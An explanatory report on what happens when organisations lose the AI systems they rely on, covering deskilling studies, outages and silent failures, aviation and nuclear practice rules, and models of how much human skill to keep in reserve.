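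- Across several trials with 1,222 people, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that AI improved immediate performance but harmed later unaided performance by about 0.4 standard deviations. The harm was concentrated among people who asked for solutions, not hints.

The participants chose how to use the AI, so these patterns do not prove that asking for explanations protects learning. Stronger or more motivated people may prefer explanations and would have learned more anyway. The comparison in Bastani's trial is more convincing because the researchers decided which students got hints. Together, the studies make it likely that people learn less when AI does the thinking they would otherwise have done themselves.

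The same difficulty affects *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), in which people solved logic puzzles in three phases and could ask for AI help only in the second. In the last phase, those who had asked for help solved 3.42 items correctly per minute, and those who had not solved 3.86. Some of that gap may have existed from the start. But people's results with AI systematically overestimated how well they would do alone, so a department cannot use its normal output with AI as evidence that its staff could take the work back.

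One reason for the loss may be that people barely remember work they did not do. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) compared 29 students who had AI with 26 who did not. Immediately after the session, 85% of the students without AI and 48% of those with it could accurately recall a line of their own code. On a later quiz, 4% of the students without AI and 41% of those with it could not recall any line. The students without AI had also spent nearly twice as long on one of the tasks, so part of their advantage may come from the extra time. Whatever the cause, someone who no longer remembered the code would be at a disadvantage if they had to repair it during an outage.

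Most of these experiments provide little evidence about months of regular use. Barcaui (2025) tested 120 people 45 days after they had studied, and those who had used a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied in the traditional way. Evidence over longer periods is mostly observational. Rismanchian and colleagues (2026) examined 3.2 million interactions on a learning platform and found that, after the release of ChatGPT, students spent less time on problems that AI could easily solve. Their results on supervised tests fell while their unsupervised results rose, as one would expect if many were using AI to answer. In *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), Yao found that signs of reliance on AI predicted smaller gains in skill among competitive programmers who used it as a substitute for their own work, but not among those who used it as a complement.

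The Norwegian trial comes closest to a controlled test of learners after months of AI use. Its less experienced doctors did their final colonoscopies without AI an average of 17 months after their first ones, yet they had not become detectably better at finding polyps. AI may have done them no harm, or they might have improved over those months if they had been searching without it. Earlier research that Pedersen and colleagues cite found that trainees' detection rates stopped rising after about 300 colonoscopies, so some of these doctors may have had little left to learn. The trial would have needed a similar group of doctors who worked without AI over the same months to distinguish between these explanations.

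## How does losing an AI system differ from losing a hospital record system?

When a hospital loses its electronic records, its doctors and nurses still make the clinical decisions. When an organisation loses an AI system, its staff may also have to make judgements or produce work that they had handed over to it.

| | Hospital record system | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| What people lose | Information, messages and automatic checks | Often judgements or finished work as well |
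| How they learn of a failure | Screens stop responding | Sometimes the same way, but the output may also be wrong while the system runs normally |
| Who has done the work without it | Older staff who used paper | Possibly nobody at the present volume or speed |
| Who loses it at the same time | Usually one hospital or group | Potentially every customer of the same model |
| Why quality falls after a takeover | Missing information, lost skill and lack of time | The same reasons, and the AI may have been better than people |

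The two kinds of system also overlap. Record systems already automate simple judgements, such as when to warn about a drug, and much hospital AI runs inside them.

### What hospitals have handed to AI

Hospitals use AI to help read scans, predict which patients will get worse, sort patients by urgency, schedule staff and manage beds (Khashu, 2026, *Operationalizing trustworthy artificial intelligence in clinical and operational workflows*). Many doctors also use AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note. *AI in Clinical Practice*, Lee's slides for an April 2026 US National Academies workshop, describes a physician signing such a note in five seconds between patients.

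Another speaker at the same workshop, Jodyn Platt of the University of Michigan, cited research that found 65% of US hospitals used AI, and 79% of those had models that came with their electronic record systems. An attack that locks the records may therefore disable the AI too, leaving staff to make its judgements themselves when they have the least information.

Some tasks are harder to take back than others. A doctor who loses an AI scribe has to write notes again, which is slow but familiar. Jinoos Yazdany, who directs AI monitoring at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), told the workshop that she never uses the scribe's draft of her assessment and treatment plan, because writing it is part of how she thinks. She would lose little in an outage, though a colleague who had let the software draft the plan for years might lose more.

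UCSF is one of the few hospital systems known to have set out to measure deskilling. Its monitoring programme also covers automation bias, workflow and the experience of patients and staff. Yazdany reported that notes had become about 5% longer but gave no figures on deskilling, so the programme has not yet provided evidence of how much skill, if any, has been lost.

Plans for losing AI are harder to find than plans for losing records. ECRI, a US patient safety organisation, warns about "digital darkness", a sudden and widespread loss of electronic systems, in connection with its 2026 list of health technology hazards. ECRI's *When Healthcare Systems Go Dark* advises hospitals to rehearse long outages and partial failures, since even a short outage can become dangerous when staff have not practised. The advice covers records, networked devices and decision support tools, but not who would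 take over an AI system's judgements. Outside healthcare, Thoughtworks, a technology consultancy, argued after a Claude outage in June 2026 that many companies prepare less for losing AI than for losing a database. It offered no figures and sells advice on such preparations.

### Failures that nobody notices

When a record system goes down, staff can usually say when it happened. A silent failure, in which the system keeps running but its output is wrong, may have no obvious beginning. Yazdany described a patient at her own clinic who had serious side effects from tacrolimus, a drug that suppresses the immune system. They decided to stop the drug, but the AI scribe wrote "Continue tacrolimus" in its note.

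One wrong note can lead to others. Lee warns that an AI system summarising a patient's history may repeat an earlier note's mistake as confirmed fact. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) describes a similar risk when several AI agents work in sequence. Each agent uses the previous one's output, so an error can grow as it passes along, and people may struggle to find where it started.

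An AI model can also become less accurate without anyone changing it. A hospital may buy a new scanner, adopt new treatment guidelines or start seeing different patients, so that its data no longer resemble the data the model learned from. This is called drift. Owens, Griffen and Damaraju interviewed 21 clinicians, computer scientists and other specialists about it for *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (2025). Most could describe a model that had failed, but in nearly all their examples, people had found the decline by chance or through an informal check.

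One of the specialists had worked at a medical institution where the laboratory system produced wrong results unnoticed for six months, until a researcher said that the data made no sense. The system seems to have been ordinary software, so silent failure is not unique to AI. But AI can also fail through drift, and staff have little reason to suspect a fluent note or a plausible risk score. The interviews cannot show how common such failures are, because Owens and colleagues found some participants through personal contacts and asked others to suggest more.

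Software companies face the same problem. An unnamed Amazon engineer told Fortune (2026) that people rely on AI so heavily that "they stop reviewing the code altogether". If this one person's account is accurate, nobody is in a position to notice faulty code that still runs.

The longer a fault in an AI system goes unnoticed, the more work staff have to take over. Suppose an AI system sorts 500 scans a day and nobody notices a fault for 60 days. Staff then have to sort 500 new scans a day and also recheck 30,000 old ones. If they can recheck 100 a day, this will take 300 days. After a record system outage, staff have to reconcile only the work done during the downtime, whereas after a silent AI failure they have to check everything since the fault began, and the organisation may not know when that was.

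Somebody also has to decide to stop a system that appears to work. Managers at the Australian hospital with the half-working record system faced that decision within days, and one interviewee still thought they had made it too late. Managers may feel even less pressure to stop an AI system. Owens and colleagues argue that hospitals may benefit from not knowing about a decline, because the law does not always hold them liable for harm they were unaware of.

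Khashu recommends designing AI to show how uncertain it is, flag unfamiliar cases and switch to a safe mode under human control when its performance drops. This would make some silent failures visible. But the proposal is untested, and it relies on the system detecting its own problem. An AI scribe that records the wrong decision with high confidence might not flag the error.

### What users did during AI outages

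Outages at the large AI providers have been much shorter than hospital ransomware attacks. Anthropic's Claude was unavailable for about 30 minutes in September 2025, according to Slashdot, and had a two-hour disruption a year later. IsAIDownNow's *ChatGPT problems on 25 November 2026* (2026) recorded errors affecting OpenAI's ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex for 4 hours and 24 minutes. Only some users reported problems, so some people in an office may have been affected while their colleagues were not.

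These outages were public, and OpenAI posted a notice on its status page. But a company that runs AI in an automated process may have nobody watching it. NoCrash's *Claude / Anthropic outage on September 29, 2026* (2026) warns that such companies often learn of a failure from a customer, or find a backlog of failed jobs hours later. NoCrash sells monitoring, so it has an interest in giving this warning, but the risk is real for any work that people no longer watch. Hospital staff would notice a missing drug chart much sooner.

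Many people wait for the service to return. After the 2025 incident, developers joked online about having to write code like cavemen. During another Claude outage in February 2026, startup founder Yuchen Jin joked that productivity in Silicon Valley had fallen by 90%. NDTV repeated the figure in its headline, *Brief Claude AI Outage Led To "90% Productivity Drop In Silicon Valley"*, though nobody had measured such a drop. Jin also said he had not written a line of code in two months, which is better evidence of how difficult a long outage might be.

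A small study gives a better idea of what people do when they can't just wait an hour for the AI to come back. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, asked 10 frequent users in South Korea to work without language models for four days and keep a diary. The participants postponed or abandoned some tasks and accepted lower standards for others. They often underestimated how long the work would take, and one adjusted her schedule or worked overtime. Asking colleagues felt like a burden, though some participants found their colleagues' answers more helpful than the AI's.

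All ten said that using AI had held back their skills. One undergraduate had never done a coding task without ChatGPT and did not think she could. She would not have joined the study if a coding assignment had been due that week. Her case is an example of never-skilling in an ordinary student. It also shows a weakness of the experiment, since people could opt out when they expected the work to be too hard.

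Six of the ten were students, and everyone knew the AI would be back after four days, so they could postpone work that an organisation facing months without it could not.

One natural experiment, Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023, seems more reassuring. *Beyond Code* (2025) describes earlier research that studied the ban's effects using software developers' activity on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Losing ChatGPT had no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of their output, and less experienced developers may even have done better without it. But this is weak evidence about what would happen now, because the research covered only a short period and developers then used ChatGPT mainly as a helper. By February 2026, engineers at major technology companies were saying that they had stopped writing code themselves, according to *OpenAI’s Codex and Anthropic’s Claude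 spark coding revolution* (Nolan, 2026).

### Losing the same model everywhere

When ransomware shut down the San Diego hospitals' computers, patients could go to nearby hospitals whose systems still worked. Organisations that depend on the same AI model may have no such alternative, because they all lose the model at the same moment and then compete for the same temporary staff and substitute services.

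On the morning of 3 September 2026, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and SpaceXAI's Grok had overlapping outages. According to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), OpenAI blamed a routing error that began at 7:43 a.m. Pacific Time and took 34 minutes to fix, although a second period of errors followed. Anthropic cited an infrastructure problem whose effects ended at 9:16 a.m. Some Grok services were disrupted for about three and a half hours.

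*Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026) reports that outages at a single provider are common, but that it is unusual for all three to fail together. SpaceXAI confirmed a failure at its computing centre in Memphis and apologised to the "compute partners" affected. Nobody has publicly confirmed that the three outages had the same cause, and they may have coincided by chance. Even so, an organisation cannot assume that two AI brands are independent unless it knows which data centres and networks each one uses.

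People who have grown used to AI may find this particularly awkward. When one participant in the South Korean study wanted another view, she usually switched from ChatGPT to Grok rather than asking a person. That option could also have failed on 3 September.

The faulty CrowdStrike update may have disrupted hundreds of hospitals in one morning, and the Romanian attack took 100 facilities offline through a single record system. AI could make such widespread failures more common if many separate organisations delegate work to the same few models. But a shared model can also fail at only some sites. One of Owens and colleagues' interviewees worried about a model that experts watch closely at a large academic centre but that breaks in a small clinic in southern Idaho, where nobody would notice. The provider's own checks might still show normal results.

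### A model withdrawn overnight

A supplier can repair an outage, but it may be unable to restore a system that has been withdrawn. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. To make sure it complied, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer, including Americans. The government was concerned about a method of bypassing the models' safeguards to make them search software for vulnerabilities, according to *The US government just forced Anthropic to pull its most advanced AI* (Siddiqui, 2026).

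Customers had no time to prepare, just as in a cyberattack. Anthropic said it had to "abruptly disable" the models, in a statement quoted in AsiaOne's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026). A planned withdrawal, by contrast, may come with months of notice.

The damage was probably limited because the models had been available for only three days (Stan, 2026, *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). Few organisations could have reorganised their staff around them in that time, and the order named only those two models. The same order a year later could have been much more disruptive. Anthropic called the action disproportionate and argued that competing models had the same weakness. If they did, a government could have applied the same reasoning to the models customers would have used as substitutes.

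An AI system, unlike a record system, can also keep influencing decisions after it is withdrawn. Frimpong argues that staff may continue to use its categories and thresholds as informal rules. An employer could stop using a biased hiring tool and still reject the same kinds of candidate because recruiters had learned which kinds the tool rated highly. This danger is plausible but unproven at Amazon, where Frimpong found no independently verified account of whether it happened. People resuming the work would need to know which of their habits came from the AI system.

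### Work that people have never done at this scale

When hospitals lost their electronic records, older nurses had once run wards on paper, with roughly the same number of patients. But AI can change the amount of work as well as who does it. Suppose a team of ten programmers uses AI to produce what would otherwise take 25 people. If the AI stops, the ten can do only 40% of the work even if they are as skilled as they ever were, so refresher training would not close the gap.

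A hospital laboratory is a closer comparison than a ward, because no realistic number of staff can work by hand as fast as an automated laboratory. AI-run customer service, fraud checks or software maintenance may also become too much for staff to do by hand, particularly if the organisation has cut staff or grown since it introduced the AI.

Two companies that tried to replace customer service staff with AI later reconsidered. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 agents. In 2025, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that too much emphasis on cost had lowered quality, and the company began recruiting people again. Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced in July 2025 that it would cut 45 jobs after introducing an AI voice bot. In August, it admitted that it still needed the roles and offered to let the staff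 stay.

Neither company had to respond to a sudden failure. Klarna kept its AI running while it recruited, and the bank changed its mind within weeks, before it had lost touch with the people who knew the work. These cases show that an employer can reverse such a decision when the AI still works and suitable staff are available. An employer that waited three years and then lost its AI overnight would find this much harder.

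### When the AI is better than the people

Much of the earlier evidence concerns skills that people have lost or never learned. But quality can also fall when staff who have kept all their skills take work back from an AI system, because the system may have been better at the task all along.

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes a study the company published in *Science* on 22 October 2026, which compared its AI system MAI-DxO with generalist physicians. Both worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI reached the right diagnosis 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with access to reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the AI scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

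If a hospital relied on such a system and then lost it, two separate losses would add up:

total loss = (M − H₀) + (H₀ − H₁)

M is accuracy with the machine, H₀ is the accuracy people in full practice can achieve without it, and H₁ is the accuracy the present staff can achieve without it. In the hard cases, M is 83 and H₀ is 36. Suppose that years of relying on AI had lowered the physicians' own score, H₁, to 30. If the hospital then lost the AI, its accuracy on these cases would fall by 53 percentage points. Practice could restore six of those points, but the other 47 would stay lost however well the hospital trained its staff.

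The gap in a real hospital would probably be smaller, because most patients are less puzzling than the journal's cases and a generalist who is stuck can call a specialist. Hospitals also lose only the benefit they were getting, so the doctors in the GPT-4 trial, who hardly benefited from the model, would have lost little without it. Performance would fall most where people had learned to follow a very accurate system closely or had stopped reviewing its decisions.

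Whether an organisation can recover from losing an AI system depends on the standard of work it considers acceptable. It has to choose between the standard people met before the AI arrived and the one patients and customers have since come to expect. If it chooses the higher standard, staff may be able to meet it only by taking fewer cases, spending longer on each and sending the hardest ones elsewhere.

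It also makes a silent failure harder to deal with. If a fault reduced the AI's accuracy on the hard cases from 83% to 60%, it would still be right more often than the physicians in Microsoft's study, so turning it off could increase the number of wrong diagnoses. But average accuracy could hide a fault that harmed one group of patients much more than others, and an attacker who controlled the system could choose its mistakes. To decide whether to turn it off, managers would need to know how the AI was failing and how well their own staff would do on the same cases, and few hospitals are likely to know both.

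### Ways in which AI is easier to replace

Some features of AI make recovery easier. A hospital locked out of its records cannot recover by buying another record system, because the patients' histories are in the one it has lost. A general-purpose AI model often needs only the document or question it is given, so a second supplier's model may be able to stand in within minutes. There may also be much less to repair. When ChatGPT's errors stopped on 25 November, users could carry on without rebuilding a network or entering weeks of paper notes.

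A second model could also coach the people taking over. It might guide a nurse through a drip-rate calculation step by step, or explain unfamiliar code to an engineer. The experiments with students suggest that hints harm learning less than finished answers do, so coaching could rebuild some skill during a long outage. Nobody appears to have tested such coaching in a real takeover.

This help is most useful when one supplier fails and the organisation still trusts the others. It would have been less dependable on 3 September, and of little use to a hospital that had cut its internet connection to contain an attack. A substitute may also share the faults that made people stop trusting the first model. If the substitute does the work itself for long enough, staff will be no better prepared when it stops too.

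## How much practice keeps people ready to take over?

US regulators require nuclear reactor operators and airline pilots to have done a minimum amount of recent hands-on work. A hospital or company that relies on AI could set a similar minimum for staff who may have to take over. How high it should be depends on how fast the skill fades, how long retraining takes and how well people must do the work alone.

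### Floors for reactor operators and pilots

*Subpart F—Licenses* of the US Code of Federal Regulations requires an operator at a nuclear power plant to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts in the role every calendar quarter. That is 56 to 60 hours, or about a ninth of a full-time job. Before resuming the role, an operator who falls short must complete 40 hours of shift work under a qualified colleague, including a full tour of the plant and the handovers between shifts.

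Quiet shifts count as much as difficult ones, so the rules also require practice on rare events. Unless the regulator has approved a different programme, operators must rehearse a loss of coolant and a loss of electrical power every year, on a simulator if necessary. Every two years, they must rehearse a longer list of events that includes the failure of an automatic control system. They must also pass an operating test every year and a written examination in each training cycle, which lasts up to two years.

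Airline pilots have a much simpler minimum practice requirement. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Pilot qualification* requires three takeoffs and three landings within the previous 90 days, in the type of aircraft the pilot will fly or an approved simulator. A pilot who hasn't met this requirement must make three takeoffs and landings supervised by a check pilot, including one takeoff with a simulated engine failure. The check pilot can ask for more manoeuvres before certifying that the pilot is proficient.

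The minimum of three landings required of pilots gives little practice at most of what the pilots in Casner's study found difficult, such as navigating and keeping track of the flight without the computer. The rule also does not mention the autopilot, so a pilot can meet it while leaving almost everything between takeoff and landing to automation.

For a hospital, the reactor rules are the better model because they combine recent work with rehearsal of rare events, a test and a supervised return to duty. But neither regulation includes a justification for its numbers. The regulators' choice of seven shifts or three landings is not evidence that this much practice is enough, or that a nurse would need the same amount.

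### Practice that the regulator could not count

In January 2013, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US airlines, encouraged them to give pilots more opportunities to fly by hand. *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), an audit report by the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, found that the FAA could not tell how often pilots flew by hand and had not checked whether its advice had changed anything. Officials estimated that pilots used automation 90% of the time, but they had no industry-wide analysis to support the figure.

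The auditors visited nine randomly selected airlines. Only two had analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot, and two discouraged manual flying in normal conditions. One airline allowed it only in "low-threat" environments, but its managers said their pilots rarely or never flew in them. None of the airlines' initial simulator programmes specified how much time pilots should spend flying manually.

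Tests did not necessarily show how well pilots could fly by hand. A pilot who conducted evaluations for the FAA told the auditors that most pilots switched on the autopilot as soon as they could during evaluations, to reduce the risk of a mistake. Pilots' own accounts of how often they fly by hand are not a reliable measure of skill either. The manual flying of the 30 pilots in Gillen's study fell below the required standard, although 80% of them had said that they usually flew by hand below 10,000 feet.

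The audit is ten years old and covered few airlines. A training rule due to take effect by 2019 added manually flown departures and arrivals to simulator sessions. But manual flying on ordinary flights is still largely a matter of advice, such as the FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022). *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), a bulletin from the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA), encourages airlines to choose suitable moments for manual flying and to use flight data to monitor how it affects precision. It notes that some European airlines require full automation except at takeoff and landing, while others encourage pilots to switch it off whenever possible below a certain altitude.

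A hospital that asks its nurses to "keep up" their paper skills could easily end up in the FAA's position. To enforce a minimum amount of practice, it would need to record who did which task without the computer, and when.

### How much skill to hold in reserve

Hours of practice are only a means to an end. Gan and Gan begin with how well people must do the work when the machine stops, and calculate how much skill the organisation needs beforehand. Their basic rule is:

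skill next period = q × skill now + skill added by practice and training

Here q is the survival rate, the share of skill that remains after one period without practice. The other important quantity is the lead time, L, which is the number of periods before new training begins to count. If nothing else adds skill in the meantime, the organisation must start with at least:

required skill ÷ q^(L − 1)

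Suppose a team needs a skill level of 1, keeps 90% of its skill each month, and starts training on the day the machine fails. The training takes four months to help. If the team starts at exactly 1, its skill falls to 0.90 after one month, 0.81 after two and 0.729 after three, so it is below the required level for most of the wait. To still be at 1 after three months, it must start at 1 ÷ 0.729, or about 1.372. The exponent on 0.9 is L − 1, where L is the four-month delay, because the new training arrives in time for the fourth month.

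The table shows the starting level that the same formula gives for other survival rates and lead times.

| Skill that survives each period | L = 2 | L = 4 | L = 7 | L = 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.05 | 1.17 | 1.36 | 1.85 |
| 90% | 1.11 | 1.37 | 1.88 | 3.54 |
| 80% | 1.25 | 1.95 | 3.81 | 14.55 |

A reserve of skill is realistic when training is short or skill fades slowly. When training takes a year and skill fades quickly, a team would have to start with 14 times the skill it needs. No team could do that, so people have to keep practising or the organisation has to find another source of help.

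Gan and Gan chose the monthly survival rate of 90% only as an illustration. At that rate, half of a skill is lost after about six and a half months. This happens to match the loss of accuracy on physical tasks in the large 2025 meta-analysis, although that analysis measured skill in different units.

Training already under way reduces the reserve a team needs. If a group of trainees will add 0.2 to the team's skill one month after the failure, the starting level required in the example falls from 1.37 to about 1.15. Doing the work may also restore skill, as it seems to have done in hospitals whose staff became more efficient at working on paper. The formula leaves out that effect, so it may overstate the reserve needed for a long outage. It is more reliable for the first days, before people have had time to relearn.

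### Why a better checker can leave a weaker reserve

Gan and Gan also simulated how much skill an organisation would choose to keep. In their simulation, people and an automated checker look for errors together. Each period, the organisation decides how much routine work to leave to people as practice and how much extra training to buy. People lose 15% of their skill per period unless practice or training replaces it. The checker is unavailable 20% of the time, in outages averaging about eight periods.

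The simulation compares three checkers that differ only in how much information they provide. The table shows what happens when each one fails after working for a long time.

| | Weakest checker | Middle checker | Strongest checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine work kept as practice | 100% | 31% | 0% |
| Errors found while the checker works | 86.8% | 91.1% | 99.3% |
| Errors found when it first fails | 75.0% | 50.0% | 21.5% |
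| Errors found five periods later | 77.1% | 69.7% | 62.6% |
| Errors found ten periods later | 77.8% | 74.6% | 71.5% |

When the strongest checker fails, the staff find only slightly more errors than the 12.6% that people with no training for the task would find. They make up most of the shortfall within ten periods because the organisation starts rebuilding skill immediately.

The organisation in the simulation lets its skill run down even though it pays for all the harm that missed errors cause. An hour of practice used to prevent several errors a year. Now it prevents hardly any until the checker fails, and by then it is too late to practise.

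This result depends on people contributing something while the machine works. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models a firm whose AI outperforms its workers, so their skill is useful only when the AI fails. In the basic model, the firm preserves the same amount of skill if the future AI is more capable, but less if the AI fails less often. A hospital where doctors review the AI's findings is closer to Gan and Gan's model, while one that lets AI sort scans alone is closer to that of Singh and colleagues. A better machine can leave people less skilled in either hospital, but for different reasons.

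The simulation's percentages come from invented parameters, and nobody has measured a fall in detection to 21.5% in a real organisation. During interruptions, the organisation with the strongest checker misses 41.3% of errors, compared with 23.0% for the one with the weakest. Over a long period that includes interruptions, however, it misses 8.8%, compared with 15.0%, so the simulation does not show that the strongest checker is a bad choice.

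Whether that is acceptable depends on when errors matter most. If errors are spread evenly over time, the low average is a good reason to accept a weak reserve. But an update that disables the checker may also introduce new errors, and an attacker can disable the checker first and act while people are out of practice. Gan and Gan therefore distinguish between minimising expected harm and setting a minimum standard that people must meet whenever the checker fails. An organisation can set a minimum standard without estimating how likely rare failures are, but it needs that estimate to minimise expected harm, and its own history may not provide it.

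In the simulation, such a standard adds fairly little to costs. If the organisation with the strongest checker had to keep enough skill to find half of all errors without it, its costs would rise by about 15%, from 0.701 to 0.807 per period. The better checker would still be well worth having, since the organisation with the middle checker has costs of 1.203. Real costs could be very different, but requiring a minimum of practice need not cancel the benefits of automation.

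### What share of the work should people do themselves?

Singh and colleagues' model also gives the share of work that would keep people's skill constant. In *The Institutional Window*, Bauer (2026) applies it to five occupations:

h = g ÷ (f × p + g)

- h is the share of cases people must work on themselves.
- g is how fast they lose skill when they leave cases to the AI.
- f is how fast they learn from cases in which the AI fails.
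- p is the share of cases in which the AI fails.

The formula comes from setting the rate at which people gain skill equal to the rate at which they lose it. If h is the share of cases they are involved in, they gain skill at a rate of f × p × h, because they learn only when they are involved and the AI fails. They lose it at a rate of g × (1 − h), because skill fades on the cases they leave to the AI. For radiology, Bauer sets g at 0.45, f at 0.40 and p at 0.10, which gives h = 0.45 ÷ 0.49, or 0.92. For software, the values are 0.55, 0.60 and 0.30, which give h = 0.75.

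Taken literally, the formula would require radiologists to read more than nine in ten scans without decisive help from the AI, and programmers to do three-quarters of their work themselves. Few organisations would buy AI on those terms. The formula also gives people a larger share of the work when the AI is more reliable, because there are fewer failures to learn from. If the AI's failure rate on software work fell from 30% to 3%, programmers would have to do 97% of the work, and if it fell to zero, they would have to do all of it.

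These results depend heavily on the assumption that people learn only from the AI's failures. Bauer tests this assumption by supposing that checking a correct result also teaches something. The table shows each occupation's share if checking a correct result teaches nothing, half as much as dealing with a failure, or just as much.

| Occupation | Nothing | Half as much | Just as much |
|---|---|---|---|
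| Radiology | 92% | 67% | 53% |
| Social work | 81% | 69% | 60% |
| Legal research | 76% | 55% | 44% |
| Software | 75% | 59% | 48% |
| Audit | 75% | 50% | 38% |

Radiology stops being the most demanding occupation when people learn about two-fifths as much from a correct result as from a failure. If they learn equally from both, the AI's reliability no longer affects the share. Singh and colleagues make a similar point in a footnote that lists other ways people might learn, including from practice that does not depend on failures.

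Bauer believes that people learn very little from checking correct results. The supporting evidence is an experiment in which inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly, but only 19.8% when the AI's suggestion was wrong. This is strong evidence that bad advice can mislead people, but weak evidence about learning, because the experiment did not test what readers could do alone afterwards. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, engineers who stayed engaged with the problem while using AI tended to learn about as much as usual, which suggests that people can learn without waiting for a failure.

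It is also unclear what h measures. Singh and colleagues include both hands-on work and closer review of the AI's work, while Bauer interprets the result as scans that radiologists read largely on their own. But a radiologist who reads a scan before seeing the AI's answer gets practice whether or not the AI is right, so there is no obvious reason for learning from this kind of work to depend on how often the AI fails.

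The input values are also uncertain, and Bauer describes them as orders of magnitude, not estimates. The high rate of skill loss in radiology rests partly on the disputed Polish colonoscopy study. The software rate of skill loss is based on falling employment among young programmers, which measures jobs, not skill. The 30% failure rate for software comes largely from 2022 and 2023 studies of security flaws in AI-written code, and today's models are much better. Changing g by half in either direction keeps the radiology result between 85% and 94%, but that test leaves the assumption about learning from failures unchanged.

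A percentage may be the wrong target. A radiologist who reads 90% of 10 scans unaided gets much less practice than one who reads 10% of 1,000. Research on forgetting suggests that the time since someone last did a task matters a great deal, and regulators accordingly set a minimum number of shifts or landings per quarter. Bauer's formula gives a good reason not to rely on a reliable AI's occasional failures for practice, but it does not establish that radiologists need to read 92% of scans alone.

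### Practising without harming patients

If the AI is better than the people, every case they handle alone for practice may turn out worse. Withholding a system as accurate as Microsoft's from real patients to keep their doctors in practice would be hard to justify.

One solution is to have people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Singh and colleagues list this among the methods that institutions use, along with AI-free settings and a minimum number of unaided cases before a trainee gets access to the AI. They also report that Shell requires early-career employees to frame a problem themselves before using AI. In medicine, the patient would still benefit from the AI, and the doctor would find out immediately when the two answers differ. The main drawback is the extra time this takes. A doctor in a hurry may also enter a careless first answer, so the hospital would have to record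 how accurate those answers were.

People can also practise on old cases or simulators. Gan and Gan cite a review that found simulation with deliberate practice taught specific medical skills better than traditional clinical training. They caution that designed exercises may not cover the range of cases people meet in ordinary work. A nurse could practise drip-rate calculations on invented patients with little loss of realism, but practice at recognising unusual tumours may require a large, varied collection of real scans.

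### Measuring whether people are ready

Someone who has done the required hours may still lack the skill, so an organisation also needs to test people without the machine. Gan and Gan propose a test that can be used for any kind of error people have to catch. The testers choose cases that have known correct answers and that the staff have not seen. They give the staff only the information they would have during an interruption. If real errors are too rare, the testers plant some. For example, a hospital could insert wrong doses into copies of old drug charts, without endangering patients.

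The test must include correct cases and count false alarms, because a nurse who rejected every dose would find all the errors. The score is:

d′ = z(share of errors found) − z(share of correct cases rejected)

The function z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. It is 0 for 50%, about 1.28 for 90% and about −1.64 for 5%. Suppose one nurse rejects 90 of 100 wrong doses but also 40 of 100 correct ones, and a second nurse rejects 75 of the wrong doses and 5 of the correct ones. The first nurse scores 1.5 and the second scores 2.3. The second is better at telling wrong doses from correct ones, and the first catches more errors mainly by being more willing to reject any dose.

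Rejecting cases more readily can still help in an emergency. In Gan and Gan's simulation, staff find 21.5% of errors when the strongest checker fails and the organisation accepts false alarms on 5% of correct cases. They would find 50.6% if it accepted false alarms on 20%, but they would have to recheck or postpone four times as many correct cases, which may be impossible on a ward already short of staff.

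Testing people with and without the machine shows how much of their performance is their own. Gan and Gan square the score so that the contributions of independent sources can be added together. The simulated team with the middle checker has a squared score of about 9.0 when the checker works and 2.7 without it. Finding 90% of errors with 5% false alarms requires a squared score of about 8.6, so the team meets that standard with the checker but has less than a third of the required squared score when the checker fails.

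Testers can also run the checker alone on the same cases. If people using the checker do worse than the separate results for people and the checker would predict, they may be deferring to it or getting the same information from both sources. A drop in the checker's own score on fresh cases can alert the organisation to a possible failure before anyone reports a problem.

A small test can reveal a large gap in skill. With 100 errors and 100 correct cases, the squared score has a standard error of about 0.8, so managers could easily tell 2.7 from 8.6. But they could not detect the loss of about 0.4 over a single period in the simulation. To estimate how fast skill fades, they would need more cases, longer intervals or combined results from many people. They can estimate the lead time from how long trainees take to become competent.

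High scores can still mislead. Planted errors show only whether people can find the kinds of error somebody thought to plant. The score also ignores speed, so a nurse who checks every dose correctly but far too slowly would still score well. Predictable tests are another problem. U.S. Department of Transportation auditors cite a 2013 NASA study which found that the responses pilots learned by practising for abnormal events under scripted conditions might not carry over to less predictable situations.

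The results can then determine the minimum amount of practice. A hospital might start by requiring one session of unaided work a month and testing staff every quarter. It can allow longer gaps between sessions if scores stay steady, or require more practice or add supervised sessions for staff below the standard if scores fall. *Human Resilience in the AI Era* (Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi, 2025) recommends periodic unaided tasks, especially for less experienced workers, because AI may either help them learn or hide that they are not learning. The minimum would differ by task, since a nurse may remember how to fill in a paper chart long after forgetting how to calculate an infusion rate. Testing individuals also does not show whether the ward, pharmacy and laboratory can take over together, so the hospital would need to run an exercise for the whole organisation.

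### Why organisations keep too little skill

An organisation pays for all of its staff's practice but often bears only part of the harm from errors. When a hospital misses a diagnosis, the patient suffers most of the harm. Gan and Gan repeated their simulation for an organisation that had the middle checker and bore only 30% of the harm. It kept less than a quarter as much skill as an organisation that bore all the harm, and its staff found 23% of errors when the checker first failed, compared with 50%. An organisation that bore less than about 3% of the harm would not invest in skill at all.

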